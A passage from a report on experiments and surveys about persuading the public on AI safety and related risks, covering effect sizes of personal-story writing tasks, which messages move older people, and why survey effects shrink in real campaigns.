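| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

Writing a personal story made both risks feel much closer, but it clearly changed policy attitudes only on satellites. The table also gives a rough idea of what the ordinary stories did. On satellites, reading one made the risk feel closer by about

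0.90 − 0.38 = 0.52

standard deviations, compared with unrelated writing. It moved policy attitudes by only about

0.67 − 0.54 = 0.13.

For science funding, the same calculations give 0.44 for closeness and roughly zero for attitudes. A campaigner may therefore make a danger feel real to people without changing what they want done about it.

Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect on attitudes to satellite security because the issue divides people less along party lines. They may be right, but they also asked more detailed policy questions in the second experiment, which could explain some of the difference. Like satellite security, AI safety is unfamiliar to most people, and in both experiments the estimated effects were larger among people who knew less about the subject. But so many people already support AI rules that a story has less room to raise support. A campaign would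 also have to persuade people to spend several minutes writing.

### What moves older people

Older people respond well to messages about work. In the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, people aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children. In Britain, Disengaged Traditionalists, nearly half of whom are retired, rated the message about workers 73, higher than any other. These results fit how people over 65 responded to the pessimistic speech in the three-country experiment described earlier.

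Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did relatively well with the oldest Americans. Disengaged Traditionalists were less engaged than enthusiasts while the British message about runaway AI was playing. Older people, like Americans in general, may find a catastrophe compelling only if its cause is familiar.

When Diffusion asked Britons to explain AI to a friend, 15% of those aged 55 and over described it as fake or deceptive, compared with 4% of those aged 18 to 24. Diffusion suggests presenting regulation as protection from corporate hype, a frame that campaigners have not tried much. This might attract people who distrust AI, but it could also weaken support for safety rules, because someone who thinks AI is mostly hype has little reason to fear what it can do.

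Personalised stories may work slightly less well on older people. In both experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues, the stories seemed to increase closeness less for older participants than for younger ones, relative to unrelated writing. Neither difference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

### From a survey to a campaign

A message that raises support by several points in a survey will usually do much less in a campaign. Researchers can make participants read a text, but many voters will never see an advertisement, and those who do can skip it or talk over it. The effect also has to last until they vote or write to someone, not just until the end of a questionnaire.

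A simple calculation shows how quickly an effect can shrink. Suppose a message raises support by 6 points when everyone reads it. The campaign reaches 40% of voters, half of those pay attention, and a third of the effect remains on election day. The overall change is

6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.4 points.

The numbers are invented, and they may understate how much the effect fades, since the speeches in the three-country experiment had no detectable effect two months later.

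Opponents would reduce the effect further. Nobody in the May 2024 experiment read both articles, and Hoes and Gilardi's participants saw headlines of only one kind. The Harvard audience heard objections, but from a moderator, who is much gentler than a rival campaign with its own advertisements. British respondents heard a message about growth alongside the others, but it didn't attack the other messages.

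Testing many messages and keeping the best one also inflates expectations, because some of the winner's lead will be luck. It will probably do less well the next time, so a campaign that picks the top message from a list of 18 should test it again on new people before spending much money on it.

Unlike these experiments, campaigns can repeat a message for months, through different speakers and alongside real news. Repetition could restore an effect that would otherwise fade. But more support would not guarantee more pressure on politicians. Far fewer people sign petitions than say they will, so a campaigner comparing two messages would learn more from counting signatures than from asking people which they found more persuasive.
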